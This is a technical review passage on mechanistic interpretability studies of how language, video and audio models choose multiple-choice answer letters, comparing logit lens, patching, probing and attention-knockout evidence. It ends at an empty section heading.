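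Wiegreffe and colleagues think their patching results also support a late switch. Patching in a state from a prompt with options labeled Q, Z, R, X makes Olmo output the new symbol reliably only from layer 29, compared with layer 24 when the prompts differ only in the order of the options. This is weaker evidence for the detour through A to D than the lens results, because the swap between letters and numbers also took effect at layer 29, and numbers cause no such detour. Layer 29 may simply be where Olmo determines which symbol to output, whatever the symbols are.

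A possible explanation is that the last token's state at first combines "second option" with "the labels are letters", which in almost all training text means B, and gets the actual symbol only when a head copies it from the prompt. If this is right, a model answering an ordinary question could give some support to "B" because the second option is right, without using the letter printed in the prompt. Experiments that use only A to D can't distinguish this from copying, because both give the same letter.

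The researchers point out that the late switch might also explain why some models do badly with unusual labels, since few layers remain after it.

### Models that fail the format

Olmo's developers saved copies of the base model during training. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested these copies on the color questions to find out when the model learns to answer with letters.

| Training steps | Accuracy on the color questions |
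|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 200,000 | 81% |
| about 652,000 (final) | 100% |

Accuracy on the color questions rose from near chance to near perfect between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, while the model still did poorly on the harder tests. Without the color questions, an observer could have attributed those poor scores to the multiple-choice format.

The logit lens shows that the copy of the model from 50,000 training steps gives the four letters almost the same score in every layer. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the right letter is usually slightly ahead. The gap becomes wide enough for the right letter to get nearly all the probability only after much more training.

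The finding that poor models don't separate the letters is partly true by definition. The researchers compute accuracy from the final scores, so a model that puts the right letter clearly ahead on every question can't be at chance. The later copies are more informative, because they show that a model can rank the letters well long before it separates them widely. A small gap can also have causes other than the format, so on a hard question it isn't evidence that the model can't use letters. The finished base model makes no errors on the color questions, but on MMLU and HellaSwag it has small gaps even where it answers correctly.

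### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, make the stronger claim that each model has one fixed layer at which it commits to an answer. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets: CommonsenseQA, QASC (questions that require combining facts), MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. They drew 100 questions from each dataset and reduced each question to four answer options.

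Their definition works as follows. For each question, the researchers take the letter that the model finally outputs. They apply the logit lens at every layer, rank the four letters by score, and note the rank of that final answer, where 1 is the highest. Then they average over the questions. If a layer's scores had nothing to do with the final answer, the average rank would be 2.5. The hard decision layer is the one at which the average falls most:

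$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[\overline{\text{rank}}_{\ell-1} - \overline{\text{rank}}_{\ell}\right]$$

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would select the largest rise, but its text describes a fall.)

Some layer always has the largest fall, even if the average goes down gradually over the whole model. The existence of such a layer is therefore no evidence of a sudden decision. The evidence has to come from the size of the fall and from whether it happens at the same layer on different questions. These are the results for QASC:

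| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank just before and at that layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 2.31 → 1.04 | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 2.35 → 1.42 | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 2.41 → 1.56 | 27% | 51% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 1.86 → 1.32 | 38% | 56% | 62% |

The paper's captions give inconsistent definitions of the "before" and "after" accuracies. In one caption they are averages over all the layers before and after the fall, while in another the same numbers are the accuracies at the single layers just before and after it.

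The layer where the answer letter appears is quite stable within each model. In Qwen and Mistral, it didn't change across the four datasets. In Llama and Granite, it changed only on SuperGPQA, to layer 23 in Llama and layer 33 in Granite. Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset didn't move it, except that Llama's layer for SuperGPQA went back to 18. Using three or five options instead of four made no difference.

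Whether the model commits to an answer at the hard decision layer is more doubtful. Qwen fits this description well: on CommonsenseQA, the average rank of the letter it finally chose went from 2.42 to 1.01 in one layer, while accuracy rose from 26 to 87 percent and ended at 86. Llama fits it badly. On MMLU-Pro, its final choice still had an average rank of 1.97 at the hard decision layer, and on three of the four datasets its final accuracy was 14 to 17 points higher than its accuracy after that layer. Mistral's final answer had already moved ahead of the other letters before the supposed decision.

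Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal propose that developers could remove the layers after the hard decision layer and keep competitive accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In Llama, those layers make up 44 percent of the model. By the paper's figures, removing them would lower Llama's accuracy on QASC from 74 percent to around 59. They also observe that the hard decision layer comes earlier in the larger models, but four models from four developers are too few to support a trend.

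### A readout compared with an intervention

In both studies, the letter appears in the second half of the model, at about the same layer regardless of the questions' subject. Their evidence differs because Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal only read intermediate states and never change them. They can therefore show when the final answer becomes visible to the logit lens, but not when the model selects it. In Olmo, the decisive patch worked at layer 24, two layers before the first large rise in the logit lens. Qwen3 could have a similar delay, in which case the choice would reach the last token before layer 25.

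Ranks also omit the size of the gaps between scores. Logits of 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 give the same ranking as logits of 12, 2, 1 and 0, although a small disturbance could change the order of the first set but not the second. A letter can also rank first among the four while hundreds of other tokens score higher. And since a letter can move up because its own score rises or because the others fall, ranks cannot provide evidence for or against competition. Wiegreffe and colleagues avoid these problems by plotting the letters' scores, the gap between the top two, and the highest score of any other token.

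The idea that a model decides in a single layer also fits poorly with the idea that it chooses the place and the symbol in separate steps. One of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's own results supports separate steps. When they labeled the options with the Roman numerals i to iv, Qwen3's accuracy on QASC rose from 57 percent at the "after" measurement to 77 percent at the end, a gain of 20 points compared with 2 for ordinary letters. Qwen3 apparently did much of the work of finding the right label later. They tracked only the labels in the prompt, so we can't tell from their data whether Qwen3 first favored A to D, as the older Qwen model did with random letters.

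To test for commitment, a researcher could patch the last token's state at layer 25 of Qwen3 and see whether later layers reverse the change. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this kind of patching at layer 24 of Olmo, and their results are better evidence for a point of commitment than the ranks are. Both groups used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which would allow a direct comparison, but Wiegreffe and colleagues don't name a decisive layer for it.

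Even a successful patch at the last token would not show whether the model had already selected an option at other positions in the prompt.

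## Choosing an option before choosing its letter

A model could answer the planet question by choosing the first option and then looking up its letter. In an ordinary prompt the first option is always A, so the answer doesn't show whether the model chose the option before the letter. To find out, researchers have varied the letters and the order of the options separately. They have also looked for the choice at token positions before the last one.

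### Finding the place, then fetching the letter

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested the two-step account as part of a benchmark for interpretability methods. They wrote the account down as a causal model with two variables:

$$X_{\text{Order}} = \text{place of the right option (1 to 4)}$$

$$O_{\text{Answer}} = \text{letter printed at place } X_{\text{Order}}$$

The account does not explain how the model finds the place. It predicts only that, once the model has a place, it fetches whatever letter the prompt has there.

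To separate the two variables, the researchers copied internal states between prompts that differ in both. One of their color-copying questions states that salmon meat is pink and offers A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink. Another version of it offers E. gray, Z. black, F. pink and L. white. Suppose a state from the second version goes into the run on the first:

| What the copied state carries | Answer the model should give |
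|---|---|
| the place "third" | C |
| the letter F | F |
| neither | D |

An answer of C is telling because C is the right letter in neither prompt.

The researchers tried this in every layer at two positions, the letter of the right option and the last token. Sometimes they copied the whole state. In other runs they copied only certain directions within it, which they found with distributed alignment search, a method that trains the directions until the swap gives the predicted answer. The score is the share of swaps that do so on test questions. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly before any intervention. The table gives the scores for the trained directions, on the color questions and on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions:

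| Model and questions | Place: average over layers (best layer) | Letter: average over layers (best layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, colors | 77% (93%) | 95% (97%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, colors | 77% (91%) | 94% (100%) |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, colors | 78% (100%) | 86% (95%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, science | 76% (88%) | 88% (94%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74% (84%) | 88% (99%) |

The scores for place should be compared with a higher baseline than those for the letter. Mueller and colleagues averaged over three kinds of prompt pair: one moves the right option, one changes the letters, and one does both. If only the letters change, the right option is in the same place in both prompts, so the predicted answer is the one the model gives anyway. A patch with no effect would pass all of these tests, scoring about a third overall for place and zero for the letter. The results for place are still far above a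 third.

More seriously, the training could create the effect it is supposed to find. It evidently can't do this for every hypothesis, because the same method largely failed to find a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it avoids this problem. In Qwen, this gave 99 percent for place at the best layer, so the state there determines the place but not yet the letter. The best layers of Gemma and Llama reached only 77 and 68 percent on the color questions, which suggests that place and letter overlap more in those models.

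In Gemma, the trained directions for an option's place in the list worked in the middle layers at the letter of the right option, and then at the last token. The letter can carry its place despite the causal mask, because that place doesn't depend on the text after it. The last token can collect the place of the right letter once something else has singled out that option. In Chinchilla, the end of the option text seems to do this. Mueller and colleagues didn't test the end of the option text, so their results don't show whether it does the same in Gemma.

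### Tags for things that belong together

The idea of a stored place comes from research on how models keep track of pairs. Lee and colleagues credit Feng and Steinhardt (2023) with first proposing that models use binding IDs, abstract tags shared by items that belong together. If a prompt puts an apple in box A and a banana in box B, "box B" and "banana" get the same tag, and the model uses that tag to answer a question about box B. Dai and colleagues (2024) then described ordering IDs, which record whether a pair came first, second or third.

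*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier analyses, which found that ordering information forms at the items in intermediate layers and then moves to the last token. Gemma's path from the right letter to the last token follows the same pattern. An ordering ID also resembles the "Nth item" feature in Chinchilla, although that feature seemed to mix position with the letter's identity.

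*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two possible pointers besides place. With a lexical pointer, the model would look up the letter that goes with the word "pink". With a reflexive pointer, it would refer directly to the item to output, here the letter F. The reflexive pointer would fail in a prompt that has no F.

A lexical pointer would be easy to miss in the salmon test. "Pink" is the right option in both versions, so the pointer would lead back to D, the same answer as after a patch with no effect. In some of the swaps that failed to show a place, the model may therefore be finding the letter through the option's wording.

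### The winner is readable after the last option

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Hugh Mee Wong, Rick Nouwen and Albert Gatt of Utrecht University looked at more positions in two models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). They used 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy and 100 questions about color. In the color questions, they wrote "this object" instead of naming the object, so that the models could not rely on remembering, for example, what color bananas are. Each prompt ended with "Answer: (", so the last token was the opening bracket.

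The researchers trained a linear probe at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. The probe did poorly in early layers, improved through the middle ones and remained good to the end. Although it was trained only on science questions, it also separated right from wrong colors almost perfectly from layer 12 onward in Llama and layer 20 onward in Qwen. The probe may have picked up how closely an option relates to the question, which would work for both sets of questions.

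The states at the option letters also depend on whether the option just before was right. This pattern was clearest in the middle layers on the color questions, where it could just reflect whether a color had appeared in the question. It was harder to see on the science questions.

The researchers then trained a second probe to identify which of the four options the model had chosen. They trained it at the line break after the last option, and separately at each token of "Answer: (". At the line break, the probe was already accurate in the intermediate layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy was low until the late layers, where it rose sharply.

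In the training prompts the first option was always A, so a probe that predicts "A" might be relying on either the place or the letter. To find out which, the researchers shuffled the letters without moving the option texts. The planet question might become:

```
C. Venus
A. Mercury
D. Mars
B. Jupiter
```

A probe that relies on place still predicts "A", its label for the first option, whereas a probe that relies on the letter predicts "C". Without retraining, the researchers scored the probes against both possible targets:

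| Where the probe looks | Scored by place | Scored by letter |
|---|---|---|
| line break after the last option | accurate in the middle layers | fails in every layer |
| "Answer: (" | fails in the late layers | close to perfect in the late layers |

This is the clearest evidence that these models represent the winner's place and its letter separately. It is weaker evidence about when the letter becomes available. Place and letter always agreed during the probes' training, so each probe could rely on whichever signal was stronger. The failure after the last option shows that the probe there relied on place, but the state could still contain the letter in directions the probe did not use.

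### Changing the winner signal

A readable signal may have no influence on the answer, so Wong and colleagues also patched it. They used two kinds of corrupted prompt. One swaps the letter of the right option with that of another option, and the other swaps the option texts. They measured how much of the effect on the logit a patch undoes:

$$F = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}}{z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

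Here $z$ is the logit of the letter that is right in the clean prompt. $F$ is 0 if the patch doesn't change that logit and 1 if it fully restores it. $F$ leaves out the other letters' logits, so it can't show whether they fall when this one rises.

To patch the winner signal, the researchers replaced only the part of the state that the four-way probe depends on. The patch had practically no effect at the line break after the last option, where the probe had been very accurate, or at the word "Answer". The effect rose sharply at the final bracket, where $F$ exceeded 1.

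The two-step account predicts part of this. When only the letters change places, Venus stays on the first line, so the signal "first" is the same in both runs and patching it should do nothing. Swapping the option texts does test whether the model uses this signal, because it moves Venus to the second line. The patch then turns "second" back into "first", and a model that used the signal should change its answer. The patch had hardly any effect here either.

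There are several possible reasons:

- The signal could be a by-product that no later step uses.
- The last token might collect its information from each option separately, so that changing the summary at the end of the list makes no difference.
- The model may use the winner's place at this position but store it in directions that only partly coincide with those of the probe.

The experiment can't distinguish between them. Wong and colleagues accept that the signal after the last option doesn't by itself determine which letter the model outputs, yet they describe the model as committing to an option before the answer prompt. Their probes support only the weaker claim that the winning option can be decoded by then.

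The large effect at the bracket adds little evidence because the bracket is the last token, where late-layer directions that predict the letter are likely to lie close to those that produce it. Changing these directions should therefore change the output regardless of how the model made its choice.

### A mark of correctness at each option

The patches at the individual options had much larger effects. Here the researchers used the direction of their first probe, which predicts whether the model will choose a given option. They changed the state only along that direction:

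$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corrupted}} + (s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}})\,w$$

The unit vector $w$ is the probe's direction, and each $s$ is the strength of the signal along it. The patch therefore changes a single number at each line break it touches. For comparison, the researchers also copied the whole state.

Once two options have traded letters or texts, there are two ways to match the clean prompt with the corrupted one. The experimenter can carry a state over to the option with the same text or to the option with the same letter. These are the values of $F$:

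| Corrupted prompt | Matched by | Llama: signal only | Llama: whole state | Qwen: signal only | Qwen: whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| letters swapped | text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.047 | 0.760 |
| letters swapped | letter | 0.870 | 0.937 | 0.450 | 0.717 |
| texts swapped | text | −0.281 | 0.702 | −0.003 | 0.713 |
| texts swapped | letter | 0.747 | 0.178 | 0.380 | 0.910 |

Wong and colleagues conclude from the "signal only" columns that the correctness signal is tied more to the letter than to the text, but the planet question suggests a simpler explanation. The clean prompt has "A. Venus" and "B. Mercury", and the corrupted one has "A. Mercury" and "B. Venus". Matching by text copies the signal from Venus in one prompt to Venus in the other. Venus is right in both, so its signal should already be high and the patch should change almost nothing. We would therefore expect a value near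 zero even if the signal belonged entirely to the text.

Matching by letter gives Venus's high signal to Mercury, which now has the letter A, and gives Mercury's low signal to Venus. If the model answers with the letter of whichever option has the high signal, it should now answer A. In Llama, this patch restored 87 percent of the effect on A's logit. So the signal works like a mark identifying an option as right, and the model then finds that option's letter.

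On this reading, the experiment is better evidence than the authors claim. It shows that information about correctness gathers at the options and that the model uses it, at least when the question comes first. The effect is only about half as large in Qwen, where a single direction may capture just part of what the model uses. The value of −0.281 doesn't quite fit this reading either, because a patch that changes nothing should score zero. Perhaps the strength of the mark also depends on the option's line.

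In the whole-state tests, when the letters trade places and the researchers match by text, Venus keeps its line and is still the right option. Only the letters differ, yet copying the states restores A's logit completely in Llama and by about three quarters in Qwen. So the line break after an option must carry some information about that option's own letter, and this information can affect the answer. This is compatible with the probe results, since the line break after the last option could hold the winning option's position without its letter. It is also compatible with the results for Chinchilla's heads, which could use such information to find the printed letter and copy it.

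When the texts were swapped and the states matched by letter, copying Llama's whole state had much less effect than changing the one number (0.178 against 0.747). The reason is unclear, but Wong and colleagues suspect that the complete state conflicts with the context it is copied into. The same patch reached 0.910 in Qwen, so the two models probably store their options differently.

### When the options come before the question

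A model can mark an option as correct at that option's tokens only if the question comes before the options. If the question comes afterwards, the causal mask prevents those tokens from using it. Even when the question comes first, some options can't be judged alone. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, whether the first hand wins depends on the second.

In an informal experiment, a researcher tested Llama 3 models with the question before the options and with the options before the question. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6 percent of its ARC-Easy questions correctly with the question first and 91.8 percent with the options first. The experiment also tested Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on vocabulary questions and its base version on finding a given word among the options. The researcher selected these combinations of model and task because accuracy was at least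 90 percent in both orders, so the results don't show how often models remain accurate when the options come first.

For each order, the researcher then listed the heads that supply 80 percent of the direct effect on the right letter. The two lists were almost identical, and the strongest heads ranked the same in both. Some of these heads attend to the line break after the right option and others to its letter. The researcher also found heads that always favor one letter, and late heads that attend to the last few tokens, as in Chinchilla. The researcher concluded that these models can't rely only on a mark of correctness at the options.

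For prompts with the options first, that conclusion follows from the mask alone. For ordinary prompts, the matching lists are weak evidence, because they contain the heads that write the letter, and the model has to write a letter in either order. A head that attends to the line break after "Venus" would be on the list whether it found that line break because of a mark there or because "Venus" matches the question held at the last token.

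In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that a model can do both. They gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked for the fruit. When the question came after the list, certain heads at the last token had queries that represented the condition "is a fruit", and these heads attended to the item that met it. When the researchers copied these queries into a run that asked for something else from another list, the model favored the item in that list that met the copied condition in 86 percent of cases.

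When the researchers blocked the 79 most important of these heads, accuracy fell from 100 to 22.5 percent, while blocking 79 random heads left it at 99.6 percent. In a version with lettered options, again with the question last, blocking 45 heads reduced accuracy to 0.4 percent. That is far below what guessing would give, so the model had probably lost more than its ability to choose among the options.

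With the question before the list, copying the queries had almost no effect. In this order the model stores a mark at each item as it goes along. Sharma and colleagues removed the marks by replacing the states at every item with states for the same word in a neutral text:

| Order | Accuracy without the marks |
|---|---|
| question first | 46.09% |
| question last | 96.06% |

The researchers also added the mark to an item that met neither the original condition nor the one they had patched in at the end of the prompt. When the question came first, the model selected that item if they applied the end-of-prompt patch in an early or middle layer. The mark made almost no difference when the question came last. Some of the matching method remains even with the question first, since queries from such prompts still worked in about 40 percent of cases when the researchers copied them into prompts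 with the question last.

Marks at the options seem to help the model with harder material. Ok and Lee took the states at the options from reading-comprehension prompts that put the passage first and inserted them into prompts that put it last. This raised average accuracy by 6 points, which closed about 40 percent of the gap between the two orders.

In the tests with marks, Llama 70B had to name the item rather than give a letter. Wong and colleagues' patching experiments, in two much smaller models, provide the evidence that a mark can also determine an answer letter. Both sets of experiments locate the mark at the option text or just after it, where the causal mask allows a mark.

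## Video and audio models: blocking the right and the wrong letters

The claim that wrong letters compete with the right one comes mainly from studies of models that answer questions about videos, images and sounds. Attention knockout suits these models well because the evidence for the answer is in the prompt. In the planet question, by contrast, the model recalls from its weights that Venus is the hottest planet, so an experimenter can't cut off that knowledge anywhere in the prompt. For a video question, an encoder turns each frame into a grid of vectors, which the language model processes like text tokens. An experimenter can then block the connections from these vectors to the question, to each option and to the last token.

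### From the video to the question to the last token

Kim and colleagues did this with four video models. Their main one is LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a 32-layer image model that they trained further on 874,000 video samples. Its input is eight frames of 144 tokens each, followed by the question and the options. The questions come from TVBench, a test designed to prevent models from answering from a single frame. Some ask whether a person puts a jacket on or takes it off, and others ask which way a cube moves. Three of the five tasks have two options, and the other two have four.

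The researchers give numbers for one task, the questions about opposite actions such as putting on and taking off a jacket. These are the relative changes in the answer's probability for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, which has 40 layers:

| Layers | Question can't attend to video | Last token can't attend to question |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | −1.2% | −1.8% |
| 6–10 | −16.7% | −2.0% |
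| 11–15 | −29.1% | −4.6% |
| 16–20 | −9.2% | −21.7% |
| 21–25 | −0.3% | −28.4% |
| 26–30 | −0.2% | −5.7% |
| 31–35 | −0.2% | −0.1% |
| 36–40 | −0.2% | −1.9% |

Information from the video reaches the question tokens up to about layer 20, and information from the question reaches the last token mostly between layers 16 and 25. Little information passes directly from the video to the last token. Even earlier, the frames exchange information with each other. Blocking this exchange in the first half of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's layers lowered accuracy by 18 to 61 percent, depending on the task, on questions the model had answered correctly. Blocking it in the second half lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 percent.

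The other models use the same route, but the effects vary in size. The largest loss from blocking the question is 47 percent in Mini-InternVL-4B and 19 percent in VideoLLaMA3-7B.

The researchers also tested whether these connections are enough. They kept the important ones in the layers where they matter and blocked the rest, including every direct connection from the video to the last token. This left LLaVA-NeXT-7B with 42 percent of its attention connections, and its accuracy on TVBench went from 51.5 to 51.2 percent. Blocking the same number of connections at random lowered it to 40.1 percent. The route through the question is therefore enough for these tasks. But "the question" includes all the options here, so the test doesn't show which part the last token needs.

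### Right and wrong options for a single video

Kim and colleagues divided the question into the right option, the wrong options and the remaining text. Each option includes both its letter and its text, such as "(A) Wear jacket". They blocked each part in turn from the last token and measured the probability of the first token of the model's answer.

Blocking the remaining text made little difference. Blocking the right option lowered the probability in the middle and late layers, and blocking the wrong options raised it. The researchers think it rises because blocking a wrong option makes the task easier. They repeated the test on the other three models but published those results only as curves, without stating how large the changes were.

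Information about the video reaches the right option in two ways. For questions about opposite actions, sequences of actions and changes of scene, most of it comes straight from the video. For questions about a moving object's direction or the number of objects, it passes through the question's words first, probably because the model has to find "the gray cube" before it can determine where the cube is going. If the prompt has no options and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as one about where the cube moves, information from the video and the question combines at the last token. The model can evidently do this task without gathering evidence at an option, but it uses the options when they are present.

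The researchers also used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of the right and wrong options through the layers. The right option's probability rose abruptly from about layer 20 and soon dominated, with no gradual phase in which the options competed. This is only weak evidence against competition. In Olmo, the choice reached the last token two layers before the lens showed much of it, so competition between the options could also be over before the lens shows a winner.

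In some cases, the right option's probability also rose when the last token lost access in late layers to the whole question, including the right option. Kim and colleagues suggest that by then the last token already has the evidence it needs, and that the late connections only amplify right and wrong options alike. This explanation doesn't cover VideoLLaMA3-7B's small rises of 2 to 4 percent much earlier, in layers 1 to 15. So a rise of a few percent can occur without blocking wrong options specifically. Without stated sizes for the rises from blocking wrong options, it is hard to tell how far they exceed this.

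The researchers also looked at questions the model got wrong, and tracked the probability of the wrong answer it chose. Information flowed through that option much as it flowed through the right option when the model answered correctly. The errors seemed to arise earlier, when the model combined the frames. If this similarity holds generally, the special role belongs to the option the model chooses, and "right" and "wrong" in these experiments mean "chosen" and "not chosen".

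### One video with sound

Suharitdamrong and colleagues extended this work to models that also process sound. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which has 36 layers and receives sound in short segments, each placed after the video frames from the same moment. They tried knockouts over windows of one to eleven layers and settled on seven.

The researchers took their questions about single videos from AV-SpeakerBench, a four-option test that requires both video and audio. One question asks what a man says just before he puts on a red jacket, so the model has to use the video to find the moment and the audio to find the answer. The researchers used eight tasks in five categories. They report 2,281 questions in total, but the task counts and the category counts each add up to 2,081.

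The knockouts cover only questions that the model answered correctly, but these can still include many lucky guesses, because the model gets only 42 percent of AV-SpeakerBench right. If it could either work out the answer or had to pick one of the four letters at random, it would work out about 23 percent of the answers and guess another 19 percent correctly. Nearly half of the questions that pass the filter would then be guesses. A real model's answers don't divide so neatly, but many of the correct ones probably rest on weak evidence. This is another reason to think of the "right letter" as the letter that the model chose.

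As in the video models, information flows from the frames and sounds to the question in the middle layers, then from the question to the last token in the late layers. The model uses both picture and sound to answer questions about what someone says. For questions about who speaks most quietly, it relies mainly on the picture, since it has to match voices to descriptions such as "the man with glasses". The researchers report only a few effect sizes, all modest. Blocking the video from the question lowered the answer's probability by about 10 percent on the questions about speech. When the model received one frame per second instead of two, the loss was 4.2 percent.

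Within the question, the evidence collects at the right letter. It reaches that letter directly from the video and sound and, in four of the five categories, also through the question's wording. The evidence then passes from the right letter to the last token. According to Suharitdamrong and colleagues, the wrong letters and the rest of the question affect the last token only through the right letter.

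The causal mask lets a wrong letter pass information to the right one only if the wrong letter comes first. If A is right, then B, C and D all come after it and can't pass it anything. With the right answers spread evenly over the four places, half of all wrong letters come after the right one. These letters must either reach the last token some other way or have no effect on the answer. The tests that the researchers list for the other models and datasets also don't include a block between the wrong letters and the right one. The safer conclusion is that blocking the wrong letters from the last token made no clear difference on average, which can hide rises on some questions and falls on others.

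### Several images and sounds

Wrong letters did matter when the prompt contained several separate images and sounds. For this part, Suharitdamrong and colleagues used AV-Odyssey, a test in which the model matches one item, the reference, with one of four candidates. If the reference is a sound, the candidates are images, and the other way round. A simplified question looks like this:

```
[four images] Which image best matches this sound? [sound]
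A. second image
B. fourth image
C. third image
D. first image
```

Suppose that the sound is a violin and the third image shows one, so that C is right.

The researchers selected 1,304 questions from seven tasks, such as recognising instruments, animals and materials. The main results use only the 1,001 in which the candidates come first, followed by the question and then the reference. Again, the researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly.

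In this order, the causal mask limits what each position can contribute:

| Position | What it could hold |
|---|---|
| the third image | what the image shows, but not whether it fits the sound |
| the sound | which image fits |
| the letter C | which image fits, but not that C stands for the third image |
| the words "third image" after C | that C is right |
| last token | all of this |

The researchers found two routes to the last token, one of which goes through the reference. In the middle layers, the four candidates exchange information, and then the candidates and the question each pass information to the reference. In the late layers, the reference passes this information to the last token. Blocking the last token from the candidates or the question had a negligible effect, so the reference plays the role that the question plays for a single video.

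The other route goes through the options. In the middle layers, the right option receives information mainly from the right candidate. It receives less from the wrong candidates and the reference, and none from the question. In the late layers, the last token attends to both right and wrong letters. Blocking the right letter lowered the probability of the answer, and blocking the wrong letters raised it. The researchers conclude that the incorrect options "actively compete" with the correct one and that the decision passes through the option letters.

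The rise shows only that the model is more confident in its choice when the last token can't attend to the other options in those layers. Competition would produce this, but so could several simpler effects, such as the right letter getting extra attention once the others are blocked. The researchers don't report the size of the rise or the probability before the block, so we can't tell how much room the probability had to rise.

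The two routes could contribute to the answer in different ways. The sound comes after all four images, so its position could hold the finding that the third image fits. The last token would then take this finding from the reference and use the options to find the letter that goes with "third image". The model would need both routes, so blocking either one should do great damage. Alternatively, each route could carry its own judgement, and the last token could add the two together. Blocking one route should then leave the answer partly intact. Blocking both at once would help to decide between these possibilities, but Suharitdamrong and colleagues don't list this test. They call the routes parallel and independent, although the options also receive a little information from the reference.

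The mask also limits what information the right option can get from the right candidate. The third image comes before the sound, so its position can supply a description of a violin but not whether the violin matches the sound. To encode the match, the option would have to get the sound from the reference and compare the two, but the reference contributes little to the option. It seems at least as likely that the option holds a description of its candidate and that the last token compares this description with what it gets from the reference. Blocking the right letter would then hurt the answer even though the letter's position doesn't encode whether the candidate matches.

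### Does "option letter" include the option text?

How to interpret all these blocks depends on which tokens the researchers counted as an option letter. If they counted only the letter, the last token can still access the words "third image" when C is blocked. If they also counted the text, the block removes the whole option.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues don't say whether they grouped each option's text with its letter, but their definitions suggest that they did. For single videos, they divide the question into the right letter, the wrong letters and the "non-option" question text. The words "The man with glasses" fit this division only if they are grouped with their letter. For several items, their description of the prompt ends with four groups of tokens, one for each option letter, and again has no separate group for the option texts. Kim and colleagues, whose method they follow, counted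 letter and text together. But the option texts could also have fallen outside all the groups, in which case no experiment blocked them.

In the results for several items, the right option takes information mainly from the right candidate. This makes more sense if the option includes its text as well as its letter, because the words "third image" specify which image to retrieve and the letter C alone does not.

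Perhaps every option takes information from the candidate it names, so that "fourth image" takes it from the fourth image. Then the connection between the right candidate and the right option would not show that evidence gathers at the winning option. The listed tests of what an option receives cover only the right option. An experimenter could check this by blocking option B from the fourth image and measuring whether the probability of answering B changes.

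If the blocked tokens do include the text, the knockouts are weaker evidence about letters than the wording suggests. A loss after blocking the right option would fit the findings in Chinchilla, where some heads attend to the end of the right option's text and others to its letter. It would also fit those in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, where Wong and colleagues found a mark of correctness at the line break after an option. Blocking the wrong options would leave the last token able to attend to only one option within those layers. Blocking the letters and the texts separately, in the same prompts, would show which the last token uses.

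### Deleting tokens that have done their work

A knockout cuts one connection in a few layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also ran a more drastic test, in which they deleted whole groups of tokens from a certain layer onward. No position can attend to a deleted token in any later layer, so information can't get around the cut. They deleted the candidates after layer 25, the wording of the question after layer 29 and the reference after layer 31. This is the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni 3B on animal recognition:

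| Deleted | Sound given, choose an image | Image given, choose a sound |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 61% | 38% |
| question wording | 62% | 38% |
| reference | 63% | 40% |
| candidates | 63% | 39% |
| all of these | 63% | 38% |

Each direction has 100 questions, so a gain of two points is a net gain of two questions and could easily be chance. Still, accuracy doesn't fall, which is informative for the questions where the model is 61 percent accurate. If the deleted tokens had still mattered, accuracy on those questions should have dropped towards 25 percent.

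The model kept its usual accuracy when, from layer 32 on, the last token could attend only to the options, the system prompt and itself, so the states of those tokens at that layer are sufficient for it. This agrees with the knockouts, in which the candidates and the question had already passed on their content.

The test doesn't show whether the last token still depends on the options, because the researchers never deleted them. After layer 31, the last token may already contain the answer, and the options may no longer affect it. Deleting the options too, from one layer after another, would show when they stop mattering. Deleting only the wrong options would test competition well, because it would also block any influence that bypasses a seven-layer window. The total number of correct answers could also stay the same while the model gets some questions newly right and others newly wrong.

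The deletions also did little harm on two tasks that the researchers had not used for the knockouts:

| Task | Nothing deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|
| birds, choose an image | 29.41% | 32.35% |
| birds, choose a sound | 33.67% | 33.67% |
| transportation, choose an image | 46.67% | 46.67% |
| transportation, choose a sound | 23.16% | 24.21% |

Only the third row is good evidence, because in the other rows the model's accuracy starts so close to chance that a deletion could hardly lower it.

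For single videos, the researchers deleted the video and sound after layer 26 and the question's wording after layer 29, but again kept the answer options. Accuracy on questions about speech fell from 50.25 to 49.75 percent. On WorldSense, another test of videos with sound, it rose from 45.75 to 46.23 percent over 1,047 questions. The deletions also made processing the prompt about 9 percent faster, which is the practical reason for deleting tokens.

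### How far the competition result extends

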